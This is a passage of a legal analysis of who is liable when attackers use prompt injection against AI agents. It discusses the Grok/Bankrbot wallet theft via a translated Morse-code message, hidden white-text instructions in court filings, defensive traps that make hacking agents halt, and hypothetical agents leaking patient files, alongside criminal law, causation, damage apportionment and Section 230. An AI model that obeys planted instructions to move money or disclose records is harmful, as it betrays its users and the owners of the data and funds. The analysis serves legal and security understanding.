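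The lie is hard to identify. If the attacker only asked Grok for a translation, the request itself contained no lie. The attacker deceived by making Bankrbot treat the result as the account holder's wish, and no human at Bankr or xAI read it before the money moved. In May 2025 a federal judge in New York threw out the wire fraud conviction of Avraham Eisenberg, who had drained about $110 million from the cryptocurrency platform Mango Markets, because prosecutors had not proved that he made a false statement to it. The Grok attacker's pretence would be easier to describe to a jury than Eisenberg's, because the attacker used a channel meant only for the wallet's owner.

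A theft charge suits stolen tokens well because the thief's method matters less. Prosecutors would need to show that the tokens belonged to somebody else, which should be easier than settling whether the owner was xAI, Bankr or the DRB holders. A theft charge is poorly suited to copied information. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), an English court held that a student who took an exam paper to read, intending to return it, had not stolen the information on it.

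If the stranger demands payment to keep the patient's file private, the demand can be a crime in itself. Prosecutors can then charge extortion without first establishing who accessed the hospital's records.

### The UK's Computer Misuse Act

The puzzle about access is easier to solve under British law. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if they know the access is unauthorised. A stranger whose text makes the hospital's assistant fetch a file has caused a computer to perform a function. The intent need not concern any particular computer, so it doesn't matter that the stranger never knew whose agent would read the page. Section 3, which covers impairing computers, also treats causing an act as doing it.

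In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent his former employer some five million emails. The High Court held that the owner of a mail server ordinarily consents to receiving messages, but not to messages meant to disrupt it. The same reasoning ought to cover an email designed to make a hospital's AI system send a patient's file to a stranger, even if the hospital's address is public, although no British court appears to have ruled on prompt injection.

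The Fraud Act 2006 also covers deceiving a machine. Under section 2, someone can make a false representation by submitting it to a system that responds to communications, with or without human intervention.

### The cases so far

As of late 2026, no one appears to have been prosecuted for injecting instructions into another party's AI agent. The closest US decision is *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a Connecticut civil case. Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself, put white text on a white background in his court filings, telling any AI that reviewed them to agree with him. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) reports that Judge Walter Spader noticed the odd blank space while reading on paper. The trick could not have worked because, according to the vendor JetStream Security, Connecticut's courts don't use AI to review filings.

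On 6 August 2026 Judge Spader called the conduct "serious litigation abuse" and banned Elliott from filing electronically (Paganini, 2026, *Invisible AI Prompts Trigger Court Sanctions*). He had found no earlier US decision directly about such conduct, so he relied on the good faith that court rules require of anyone who files a document. The ruling is therefore little help against an outsider who files nothing with a court. Kilpatrick's *Prompt Injection Hacking* points out that a competitor could hide similar instructions in an ordinary business letter, where no professional rules apply.

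Prosecutors do pursue people who use AI as their own tool. In November 2026 three people faced charges of using it to impersonate executives and lawyers and steal about $129 million, according to SecurityWeek's *3 Charged in Scheme to Use AI to Impersonate CEOs and Attorneys* (2026). An executive order of 2 June had directed the Attorney General to prioritise AI-enabled hacking and fraud. The order relies on existing statutes and creates no new offence, as the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) explains, so it does not resolve the uncertainty about planted text.

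### Researchers, pranksters and defensive traps

A security researcher might send an AI agent the same text as a thief. Since May 2022 the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors to decline a case if the evidence shows good-faith security research. To qualify, the person must have accessed the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, tried to avoid harm, and used the findings mainly to improve security. Looking for flaws to extort the owner doesn't qualify. Selling a wallet's tokens within minutes and keeping a fifth of the money as a "bounty" presumably wouldn't either.

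The policy gives researchers no rights in court, and the department can change it. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* stresses that the policy also has no effect on civil claims. Albert and colleagues warn that good motives are no defence to the access offence, because it requires only an intent to gain the access. Companies have shown some willingness to describe manipulation as hacking, as when OpenAI accused the *New York Times* in a 2024 court filing of having "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts. Researchers also face claims under copyright and contract law, two of the risks covered in *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024). They are much safer if they get the company's permission before they start.

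No comparable policy protects pranksters, so their liability depends on what they intended and what happened. Making a chatbot answer one question in silly verse hardly damages it. But the Department of Justice's manual counts graffiti on a rival school's football website as damage, so a joke isn't automatically lawful. A prank that corrupts an assistant's memory and spoils its answers to other people would be riskier, and could be a felony if it caused at least $5,000 of losses in a year or damaged at least ten computers.

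Website owners also plant text to turn away AI agents that copy their pages or steal from them. Researchers at the security company Tracebit put forbidden requests, such as one for help with anthrax, next to stored passwords. *Hiding Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, on Schneier's page, quotes a report that this was often enough to make an AI hacking agent shut down. Stopping someone's agent arguably impairs its availability, but an intruder who complained would get little sympathy. An owner runs little risk by telling scrapers to leave, but telling a visitor's agent to delete its user's files is an attack on that user, and the CFAA has no exception for retaliation.

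These cases are a problem for Khanna's proposal to extend "exceeds authorized access" to cases where somebody compels an authorised system to act outside its user's objectives. Taken alone, that wording would also cover a defensive trap, and even the joke that opens his article, which tells AI readers to find it "extremely insightful". Congress would do better to copy the British approach and punish anyone who causes a computer to act and does so intending to obtain data unlawfully, with an explicit exception for good-faith research.

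### Finding the attacker

Prosecutors cannot convict an attacker nobody has identified, and a victim who wins a civil suit can collect only what the attacker can pay. US victims can sue an unnamed "Doe" and ask the court to order a platform to hand over account records, but those records may lead only to a disposable email address. A blockchain shows where stolen tokens went but not who controls the receiving wallet. The DRB holders reportedly identified the attacker themselves, which few victims could do.

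Suspects who live abroad are also harder to arrest. Congress extended the CFAA to some conduct abroad in 2001, as the Department of Justice manual explains, but prosecutors still need another government to make the arrest. The United States has no extradition treaty with Iran, for instance, so any Instagram hijackers who live there are fairly safe from arrest on U.S. charges unless they leave.

Even an attacker who is identified and lives in the victim's country may have spent the money. Victims can generally sue under the CFAA only if they have lost at least $5,000, and the law defines loss mainly as the cost of investigating and repairing the system and of any interruption to service. The value of stolen tokens doesn't clearly count, so their owner would probably need an ordinary claim for fraud or for taking property. The ten wallet customers in the earlier example each lost $1,000, which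 is too little to justify hiring a lawyer for such a claim.

The company that ran the agent has a known address, usually has some money or insurance, and holds the logs that show what happened. A victim therefore has good reason to sue it even when the attacker is far more to blame. The legal basis for such a claim is unsettled. Mondaq's *Prompt Injection Social Engineering Attacks on AI* suggests that a company that failed to test for prompt injection might be liable under negligence law, product liability law, or laws that don't yet exist.

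## Does the attacker's deliberate act relieve the companies of liability?

When a victim sues the company behind an AI agent, the company can argue that a criminal took the money and that nobody at the company wanted that to happen. Courts have accepted this defence in some cases and rejected it in others, mostly depending on whether the defendant had a duty to guard against that sort of crime. It is uncertain how they will treat prompt injection. The law firm Hogan Lovells expects that some courts may see the misuse of an AI system as a break in the chain of causation, while others may see it as foreseeable. If the defence fails, the next dispute is over how much of the thief's share of the damages the company must pay.

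### Why the but-for test can't divide a loss

The but-for test is by far the most common test of factual causation in criminal law and tort law (the law of compensation for wrongs), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. Suppose a thief plants text that makes a wallet agent send away $200,000. The theft required the thief's text, a model that obeyed it, and software that let the agent pay such a sum to a stranger. Without any one of these, the money would still be in the wallet, so the thief, the developer and the integrator are all factual causes of the loss under the test. A court can use the test to clear people whose actions made no difference, but not to divide the loss among the rest.

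The test can also clear too many people. Suppose the developer's classifier should flag suspicious payments, and the integrator's software should hold every payment that the classifier flags. The classifier misses the thief's payment, but a bug in the software would have let it through even if it had been flagged. Fixing only one of the two would not have prevented the theft, so each company can truthfully claim that the theft would have happened without its own mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when several parties fail to prevent a harm in this way, courts mostly hold none of them liable, even if all of them were careless. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) calls the lack of any responsible party in a group decision a "responsibility gap", and illustrates it with two factories that can pollute a river. In the wallet case the thief remains responsible, but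 that does little to help a victim who can't find the thief.

Lawyers can partly solve this problem with the NESS test, which *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares with a mathematical definition of causation. Under the test, a failure is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm. The thief's text and the faulty classifier would have been enough together, even with working software, so the classifier's failure is a cause. By the same reasoning, the software bug is also a cause. But the test still gives only a yes-or-no answer about whether each failure was a cause.

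### Degrees of responsibility

*Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, scores responsibility by degree instead of treating it as all or nothing. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, every voter contributed, but none seems as responsible as each of the six winning voters in a 6–5 election. A party that isn't a cause of the outcome scores 0. Any other party scores 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that party. In the 6–5 election, *k* is 0 for each winning voter, because switching that one vote would reverse the result, so each scores 1. In the 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch first, so each voter scores 1/6.

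In the wallet theft, the scores depend on whether one working safeguard would have been enough. If either company's safeguard could have stopped the thief on its own, *k* is 0 for the thief, the developer and the integrator, and each scores 1. In the case of the classifier and the payment hold, stopping the thief required both safeguards, and both failed. The thief still scores 1, since there would have been no theft without the planted text. The developer scores 1/2, because a better classifier would have prevented the theft only if the integrator's software had also changed. The integrator also scores 1/2, because its repair would have needed a working classifier. Both companies therefore bear some responsibility, whereas neither would under the but-for test.

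However, these scores are not shares of the loss, because they need not add up to 1. Three scores of 1 add up to 3, and the scores of the eleven voters in the 11–0 election add up to 11/6. Also, if ten safeguards were all needed to prevent the harm and all ten failed, each failure would score only 1/10, so a company would look better the more careless its partners were. That is reasonable in a measure of how close each party came to making the difference, but it would be a strange way to set compensation.

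Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives they had. A thief and a distracted programmer can both have a degree of responsibility of 1, and the degree is the same whether the missing precaution would have cost ten dollars or ten million. Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge in a separate measure, the degree of blame, which is a party's expected degree of responsibility given what it believed before it acted. In their example, only one of ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but if nobody knows who has the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

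If ten wallet companies all leave out a payment limit and a thief is sure to attack one of them at random, the companies are in much the same position. Negligence law gives the same result as the responsibility score here, because only customers of the company the thief attacks have a loss to sue over, so the other nine companies pay no damages for the same mistake.

It may also be wrong to judge a party by what it believed rather than by what it should have known. Chockler and Halpern imagine a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 given what the doctor knew, but quite high given what a doctor should have known. Bankr would be to blame on either basis, because its founder already knew that strangers could persuade Grok to hand over its funds.

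### When a free choice breaks the chain

In a 1959 book, also called *Causation in the Law*, Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré argued that judges rely on everyday ideas about causes. They treated most of the conditions necessary for a harm as background, like the oxygen in a burning house, and counted only free, informed human actions and abnormal coincidences as causes. If one of these comes between an earlier act and the harm, it breaks the causal chain, and the earlier act becomes background too. On this view, the thief's message caused the loss, and the programmer's failure to set a payment limit was part of the background.

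The rule can protect even people who meant to do harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who sets a bomb against a prison wall, almost certain that the blast will kill a guard. The fuse goes out, and a passing stranger relights it to enjoy the explosion. Under the standard doctrine, the bomber didn't legally cause the guard's death. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds support in experimental psychology for Hart and Honoré's emphasis on abnormal events and free choices. The rule therefore seems to reflect how people ordinarily judge causes, though that doesn't prove it allocates losses fairly.

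A later act breaks the chain of causation only if a responsible person does it voluntarily, without coercion, for reasons that the defendant didn't supply, and usually with intent to do the harm. A thief who plants text for an agent to read meets all these conditions, but a user who asks the agent to summarise an email containing that text does not, because the user intends no harm.

The AI agent can't break the chain of causation either, because it is not a responsible person. California has a similar rule in a statute, AB 316. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) explains that the statute stops a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomous operation as a defence in itself. But a company can still argue that the attacker, rather than the AI system, is to blame.

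### Crimes that the defendant should have expected

Courts make an exception to the rule where the defendant's duty was to guard against the very act that occurred. Otherwise, a security guard who slept through a burglary could always escape liability because the burglar acted deliberately.

The leading English case is the House of Lords' decision in *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970). In 1962, three officers took a group of young offenders to an island for a training exercise. The officers went to bed, contrary to their instructions, and seven offenders escaped, took a yacht and damaged another. The government argued that nobody can be liable for the wrongs of another adult who isn't their employee or agent. Lord Reid replied that the officers would be liable for their own carelessness, since the theft of a boat was "the very kind of thing" they should have expected. The Lords let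 the case go to trial.

Lord Reid held that a wrongdoer is liable for someone else's later act only if that act was very likely, not merely foreseeable. A judge applied this test in *Lamb v Camden LBC*, in which squatters did nearly £30,000 of damage to a house that the council's work had left uninhabitable. He found the damage too remote for the owner to recover it from the council, and the Court of Appeal upheld his decision in 1981.

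American judges frequently follow the American Law Institute's Restatements, which summarise state law but don't bind courts. Under section 19 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, conduct can be careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits the improper conduct" of somebody else. Section 34 limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. For example, an integrator that carelessly let its agent miscalculate exchange rates would not be liable for a theft by prompt injection, because the risk of theft isn't what made the miscalculation careless. If the integrator had carelessly let strangers' text trigger payments, section 34 wouldn't rule out liability, because the risk of theft is what made that careless.

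Under section 34, the fact that the attacker acted deliberately has no special importance. *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009) illustrates this with a badly made car that stalls on a railway line. If a train driver has time to stop but deliberately hits the car, its manufacturer isn't liable for the resulting death, because nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. The same reason would apply if a sinkhole had swallowed the car. Open Casebook notes that the previous version of the Restatement led to much the same conclusions through different reasoning. It kept the idea of a "superseding cause", but didn't count a crime as one if it was a foreseeable consequence of the defendant's negligence.

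The closest American cases to prompt injection concern stolen data. In *Dittman v. UPMC*, hackers stole the personal and financial information of 62,000 current and former employees of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC), and the employees alleged that criminals had used it for fraud (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *Pennsylvania Supreme Court Recognizes Common Law Duty to Safeguard Personal Data*, 2018). The trial court dismissed the negligence claim. According to Locke Lord's *Dittman v. UPMC* (2019), the court feared that such claims could overwhelm the judicial system, thought employers already had enough reason to protect their data, and pointed out that UPMC was itself a victim.

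Pennsylvania's Supreme Court reversed that decision in November 2018. It held that UPMC owed its employees reasonable care because it had created the risk by requiring them to provide the data and storing it on internet-connected computers, allegedly without adequate security. According to Hunton Privacy Blog's *Supreme Court of Pennsylvania Ruling on Common Law Duty* (2018), the hackers' crime did not end UPMC's liability, because UPMC's alleged conduct had created the situation they exploited. Ropes & Gray (2019) reported that this was the first time a state's highest court had formally recognised such a duty. However, the court had to accept the employees' allegations as true at that stage, so it didn't decide whether UPMC had been careless.

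### What this means for prompt injection

An integrator that connects an agent to its customers' wallets creates a risk much as UPMC allegedly did, and the risk is public knowledge. LLRX's *Prompt Injection*, for example, quotes Anthropic's warning to users of its Cowork agent that the chances of an attack are "still non-zero". A company that has read its supplier's documentation can hardly call such an attack unforeseeable. Lawyers interviewed for Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect foreseeability to become easier to argue if there are more hacking incidents involving autonomous agents.

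English law may be harder on victims because Lord Reid required the crime to be very likely. An attack seems very likely on an agent that reads public posts and controls a large wallet, but less likely on an internal assistant that seldom reads text from strangers.

A victim also has to show that the company did less than a reasonable company would have. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) mentions one common formula, under which conduct is negligent if the probability of harm multiplied by its size exceeds the burden of avoiding it. In the earlier wallet service example, leaving out the $100 payment limit would be negligent if the burden of the limit, including inconvenience to customers, was less than the $9,000 a year it would have saved. An integrator that had sensible limits would have a good defence even if money was still lost.

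*The AI Criminal Mastermind* also cites the English case of *Bolam*, under which professionals aren't negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their peers accepts. Developers could rely on this rule once there are accepted standards for agent security. Until then, a court has little settled practice to guide it in deciding what a reasonable company would do. Bankr's practice would count against it, because the company had once judged a block on Grok's posts necessary.

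Developers have a stronger argument than integrators that somebody else's act broke the chain of causation, because they are further from the loss and don't choose what the agent may do. They could also blame the user. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* gives the argument that somebody who "jailbreaks" a model, or talks it out of its safety rules, breaks the chain. *Operational Agency* (2026) accepts that a malicious prompt can be a superseding cause, but adds that a developer may still bear some liability for carelessly making a tool so easy to exploit. Those two claims are hard to reconcile in ordinary negligence law, because a superseding cause ends the earlier party's liability altogether. If the developer was careless because the tool was so easy to exploit, section 34 suggests that the prompt wasn't a superseding cause.

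Much of the argument will be over how precisely to describe the harm. A victim of the Grok theft could call it theft by prompt injection, which every developer expects. xAI could describe it as a Morse code message that one bot translated and another obeyed after somebody sent the wallet a membership token, a sequence that presumably nobody at xAI had predicted. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, wants courts to use broad categories when deciding whether a developer owed a duty, so that injury through an agent's misalignment, malfunction or misuse would count as foreseeable. Abungu argues that developers often choose performance over predictability and shouldn't be able to use the resulting unpredictability as a defense.

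This is a good reason not to excuse a developer merely because its model failed in a new way. But Abungu confines the proposal to personal injury, so it wouldn't help the owner of an emptied wallet. It would leave carelessness and remoteness to the facts of each case. Yao also objects that foreseeability at this general level may show that a developer owed some care but can't settle how to divide fault among several parties.

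### Whom does a company have to protect?

The seller of a popular product isn't normally liable to every victim of its misuse, even though almost anyone can foresee that some criminal will misuse it. Goldberg and Zipursky think the Restatement (Third) overlooks this. They argue that its sections on third parties, read together, would make people generally liable for carelessly increasing the risk that someone else will commit a wrong. Under that reading, a person who helped a friend get a car loan, knowing of the friend's road rage, could be liable to anyone the friend later hit. Courts reject such claims. For instance, a federal appeals court dismissed a suit against a fertiliser manufacturer over a terrorist bombing, finding both that the manufacturer owed no duty and that the bombing was too remote from its conduct.

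Goldberg and Zipursky accept that courts sometimes hold people liable for enabling another's wrong, but on narrower grounds than carelessness and foreseeability alone. The Restatement sections they criticise cover physical harm, but most victims of a wallet theft lose only money. Many courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in *Dittman* that this restriction didn't bar the employees' claim, but courts in other states could decide otherwise.

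Lord Diplock took a similarly narrow view in *Dorset Yacht*. He reasoned that everyone runs some risk of crime, and that the victim ordinarily has a claim only against the criminal. The officers owed a duty only to people whose property was near enough for the escaping offenders to take or damage, because carelessness exposed those people to a special risk.

The integrator's customers are in the position of the yacht owners, because they have put money or records within reach of a particular agent and the integrator knows who they are. The patient whose file the hospital assistant leaks has a similar claim to protection, even without a contract with the software firm. People who held DRB elsewhere and lost money when the thief's sale lowered the price are much more like the general public and would probably have no claim.

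A developer that sells access to a general-purpose model is like the fertiliser manufacturer in that it doesn't know most of the people whom a misused product could harm. Unlike the manufacturer, it can keep correcting the model after the sale, and it often knows much more about the weakness than its customers do. A victim would have a stronger case against a developer that knew its model had become worse at resisting injections when operating a wallet, promoted it for that use and didn't warn anyone. Strict product liability, where it applies, doesn't require proof of carelessness, and separate rules govern platforms' responsibility for helping wrongdoers.

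### Dividing a $200,000 loss

Suppose a court holds both companies liable for the $200,000 theft, and nobody can trace the thief. For illustration, say the jury assigns 70% of the responsibility to the thief, 20% to the integrator and 10% to the developer.

Under *several liability*, each party pays only its own share. The integrator owes $40,000 and the developer owes $20,000, so the victim recovers $60,000 and bears the thief's $140,000 share. Under full *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect the whole $200,000 from either company. If the developer paid it all, it could usually claim $40,000 from the integrator but would have to pursue the thief for the other $140,000. Some jurisdictions instead divide a missing party's share among the others in proportion to their own shares. The integrator would then bear $133,333 and the developer $66,667.

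The American Law Institute wrote a separate Restatement on apportionment after almost every state had adopted comparative liability, according to its *Torts* page. Under section 14 of that Restatement, a party that failed to protect the victim from "the specific risk of an intentional tort" is responsible for the intentional wrongdoer's share as well as its own. Suppose only the integrator had a duty to guard against the attack, and the developer's 10% reflects a different mistake, such as carelessly misreporting its test results. The integrator then owes its own 20% plus the attacker's 70%, or $180,000, and the developer owes $20,000. If both companies had that duty, the developer could owe up to 80%, or $160,000, although the victim could never collect more than $200,000 in total.

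| Rule | Most the integrator could owe | Most the developer could owe | Victim's recovery if both can pay | Victim's recovery if the integrator is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $40,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Section 14, duty on the integrator alone | $180,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Section 14, duty on both | $180,000 | $160,000 | $200,000 | $160,000 |
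| Full joint and several liability | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |

The last column matters because many integrators are small firms, and a large theft could bankrupt one. If that happens, Section 14 helps the victim only if the developer also had a duty to guard against the attack. Full joint and several liability would protect the victim completely, but a developer with 10% of the responsibility would bear the entire loss if it were the only party with money.

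American states disagree about section 14. In *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (Indiana Office of Court Services, 2013), a business owner had a duty to protect a customer from a foreseeable crime. The customer's estate argued that a careless defendant shouldn't be able to reduce its share of liability by pointing to the crime it had a duty to prevent. Courts in Kansas, Florida and Tennessee have accepted versions of this argument. An Indiana appeals court had adopted section 14 a year earlier (Indiana Office of Court Services, 2012), but the state's Supreme Court declined to do so. Indiana's legislature had told juries to compare intentional acts with negligent ones and had abolished joint liability in such cases. Alaska, Idaho and North Dakota have similar laws.

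The Indiana court also thought it would be incongruous to make the owner pay the criminal's share when the law gave him no right to claim it back. This reason carries little weight when the attacker can't be traced, because a right to claim the money back would then be worthless. It seems fairer to place the risk of a missing thief on a company that had a duty to stop the theft than on the customer who relied on the company.

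Even under several liability, though, a jury won't necessarily assign the largest share of fault to the thief for acting intentionally. Indiana juries may consider how much each party contributed to the harm as well as how badly it behaved, and the state's Supreme Court has upheld a verdict that assigned more fault to a careless landowner than to the attacker. If a jury assigned 60% of the fault to the integrator, 30% to the thief and 10% to the developer, the victim of the $200,000 theft would recover $140,000 instead of $60,000.

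Evidence for those percentages could come from the agent's interaction logs, which Yao proposes using as the main evidence of where an agent departed from the task its user had authorised. But whether the integrator should have given the agent so much power can't be determined from a log, and that would probably affect the integrator's share more.

### An equal split without proof of fault

The UK avoids most of these arguments for authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal deceives somebody into sending money from their own bank account. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse most consumers who fall for it, and the sending and receiving firms share the cost equally. The criminal's deliberate deception triggers the reimbursement, so neither firm can use it as a defence. The victim doesn't have to prove that either firm was careless.

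The Payment Systems Regulator charges the receiving firm because that firm provides the account the fraudster uses. Its *Practical insights for consumers and firms* describes the split as fair, and as an incentive to make such accounts harder for fraudsters to keep. Before the rule, a receiving firm had much less financial reason to care about the other bank's customer.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that the monthly value of these frauds was about 21% lower in the first year of the rule than in 2023. The reduction amounts to £73 million a year, against extra costs to the firms of £44–56 million. The evaluation found no evidence that changes in consumers' behaviour had affected reported fraud, although some people worry that consumers will become careless if they expect a refund.

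It is less certain how much of the drop in fraud the rule caused. The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group. Many victims of longer-running scams also hadn't reported them yet, and some fraud may have moved to payments the rule didn't cover. But fraud fell most at the firms that had previously had the highest rates, as one would expect if the rule had changed their incentives.

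The scheme has limits. The share of lost money that victims recovered rose only from 54% to 65%, partly because the rule excludes some payments and lets firms refuse to reimburse consumers who ignored warnings. Firms don't have to reimburse more than £85,000 per claim, and they may deduct up to £100. In roughly the first nine months, only 67% of receiving firms paid their contribution within the five-day limit, although firms told the regulator that some delays were administrative.

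The rule would not cover the Grok theft, because it excludes payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and applies only to payments between UK accounts. Prompt injection also fits the rule poorly, because the thief deceives the agent and not the consumer, who may never have authorised the payment.

If a similar rule split the loss from the $200,000 theft equally between the two AI companies, each would pay $100,000. The victim would recover everything without a trial over percentages. But the developer would pay five times the share the jury gave it, no matter what it had done to make the model safer. An equal split is easier to justify between two banks, which do similar work and can each block a suspicious payment or account. It is also easy to tell which two banks handled a payment, whereas an AI product may combine several companies' models and tools. In the Grok theft, one would first have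 to decide whether xAI should pay as the bot's developer, even though Bankr had never asked xAI to connect the bot.

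## Does platform law protect a company whose AI acts on a stranger's words?

A company that expects to lose an argument about whether it was careless may be able to avoid that argument altogether. Websites have done this for three decades by pointing out that someone else wrote the harmful words. US and EU law both largely shield *intermediaries*, services that carry, store or display content supplied by others. If someone posts a libel on a forum, the author is the wrongdoer, and the victim can sue the author. If the forum owner were also liable, they would have to read every post in advance or delete anything that looked risky, including many true posts.

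xAI and Bankr could both try this defence over the theft from Grok's wallet, since the attack began with a stranger's post. But the defence weakens as an AI system does more with the stranger's words. A system that quotes them is much like a forum, whereas one that spends money because of them is not.

### What Section 230 requires

Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996. To use it, a defendant must establish three things:

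- It provides or uses an *interactive computer service*, which covers almost any website or app.
- The claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information.
- Another person or company, known as an *information content provider*, supplied that information.

In *Doe v. Snap, Inc* (2025), an ordinary example from the Delaware Superior Court, a child's guardian sued Snap, Verizon, Apple and a man. According to the court's summary, the companies argued that the man had created all the content and that the claims treated them as its publishers. The judge granted their motions to dismiss.

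A US website normally keeps its Section 230 protection even if it knows about unlawful content. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), somebody posted adverts for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Strangers rang to threaten him, and he complained to AOL. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred his claim even though AOL knew about the posts. The law leaves victims to sue the author instead, but nobody ever identified the author in Zeran's case. Victims of prompt injection will often be unable to identify the attacker too.

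The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a website can be one alongside its users. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, explained how in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). Roommates.com made people who were looking for a flatmate state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children. It then used the answers to decide which listings to show them. The court held that a website loses its immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful, and that requiring those answers did so. The site kept its immunity for whatever users wrote in an open comment box, even if it was discriminatory. (Roommates.com eventually won in 2012, when the court decided that the housing law didn't cover the choice of a flatmate.)

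### Quoting the stranger

Suppose a stranger publishes a page falsely claiming that a restaurant poisoned its guests. When a user asks an AI assistant about the restaurant, the assistant quotes the page word for word and links to it. The company behind the assistant seems to meet all three conditions, as a search engine would if it showed the same sentence under a link.

The assistant picked that page out of many, but US courts usually treat selecting and ranking content as part of publishing it. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had amplified fraudulent Facebook adverts for Chinese penny stocks, according to *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog. A federal judge in California dismissed the case on 24 March 2026 because the scammers alone had written the adverts and Meta's tools would have promoted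 any other advert in the same way.

Grok's reply in the wallet theft could belong in this category. Turning Morse code into English produces new text but adds nothing to the message's meaning. If the attacker's message already contained the tag for Bankrbot and the request for tokens, xAI could argue fairly convincingly that the attacker supplied all the information. The argument fails if Grok added the tag itself, because the tag directed the request to Bankrbot.

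### Rewriting the stranger's words

Section 230 protects a company only when the information comes from "another" content provider. Most AI assistants paraphrase what they read, and Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm, asks whether the paraphrase is still another provider's information or the company's own speech.

The closest ruling is *Bouck v. Meta*, which the same judge decided on the same day as *Suddeth*. The victims of a similar stock fraud alleged that Meta had helped write the adverts. Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool uses generative AI to produce variations of an advertiser's text and images. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, describes what happened when a Reuters journalist asked the tool for an advert about making 10% weekly returns. The tool produced that advert and several others, including one that offered people living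 "paycheck to paycheck" a steady weekly income from a "proven system". The judge pointed out that the journalist had not supplied that language. He rejected Meta's Section 230 defence at that stage because Meta had allegedly created some of the false statements itself.

Meta still won *Bouck* on 11 June, when the judge dismissed the case because federal securities law bars state-law claims of this kind. In July another judge dismissed two related cases for the same reason. The March ruling is therefore a trial judge's view of unproven allegations, which other courts can reject.

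The best argument for immunity is that an AI tool works the same way whatever its user wants. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter criticise *Bouck* on this ground, pointing out that courts already treat advertising tools as neutral even when the provider knows that some customers use them unlawfully, and that generated text depends on what the user puts in. The argument has some force, because an operator can't check every claim on the web, and if it were liable for every falsehood it summarised, it might refuse to discuss any restaurant with a bad review. But neutrality towards customers doesn't answer the point about authorship, because the scammers asked for an advert and the system supplied lies they had not thought of.

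A company has a better case for immunity when its AI repeats a planted falsehood than when the AI invents one. If the assistant tells its user that "several guests fell ill" at the restaurant, the wording is new but the lie is still the stranger's, and under *Roommates.com* immunity depends on who contributed to the unlawful part. If the assistant adds that two of the guests died, the company alone is responsible for the addition. In a Daily Journal article arguing against immunity, a lawyer for the activist Robby Starbuck leaves room for this distinction. The lawyer expects AI companies to claim that their chatbots merely "remix" existing information, and replies that this defense should fail if the plaintiff can prove that the falsehood had never existed before, which a plaintiff who has found the planted page can't do.

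No US court appears to have ruled on a case in which an AI repeated a lie planted by an outsider. The defamation cases so far concern false statements the AI made up, and the companies have defended themselves on grounds other than Section 230. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because a reasonable reader in the circumstances wouldn't have believed the output. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Delaware Superior Court, 2026), the plaintiff sued over 22 statements by Google's AI products, including made-up criminal convictions. Google didn't raise Section 230 in its motion to dismiss, and the judge allowed the case to proceed on 24 July.

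*Starbuck* includes a dispute about manipulation. Starbuck relies on statements in which Google's AI supposedly admitted giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users and having an engineered bias against him. Google replied that manipulative prompts could have produced this "admission". The judge refused to assume this before seeing any evidence, but it will matter later, because a person who talks a chatbot into a falsehood is partly the author of that falsehood. According to *Reason*, the law professor Goldman has suggested that courts might treat the model and the user as co-creators. The same article quotes the legal scholar Jess Miers, who finds it hard to justify liability where a company had reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately got around them. Her point is sensible, but it is a defence to negligence, and Section 230 doesn't depend on how good a company's safeguards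 are.

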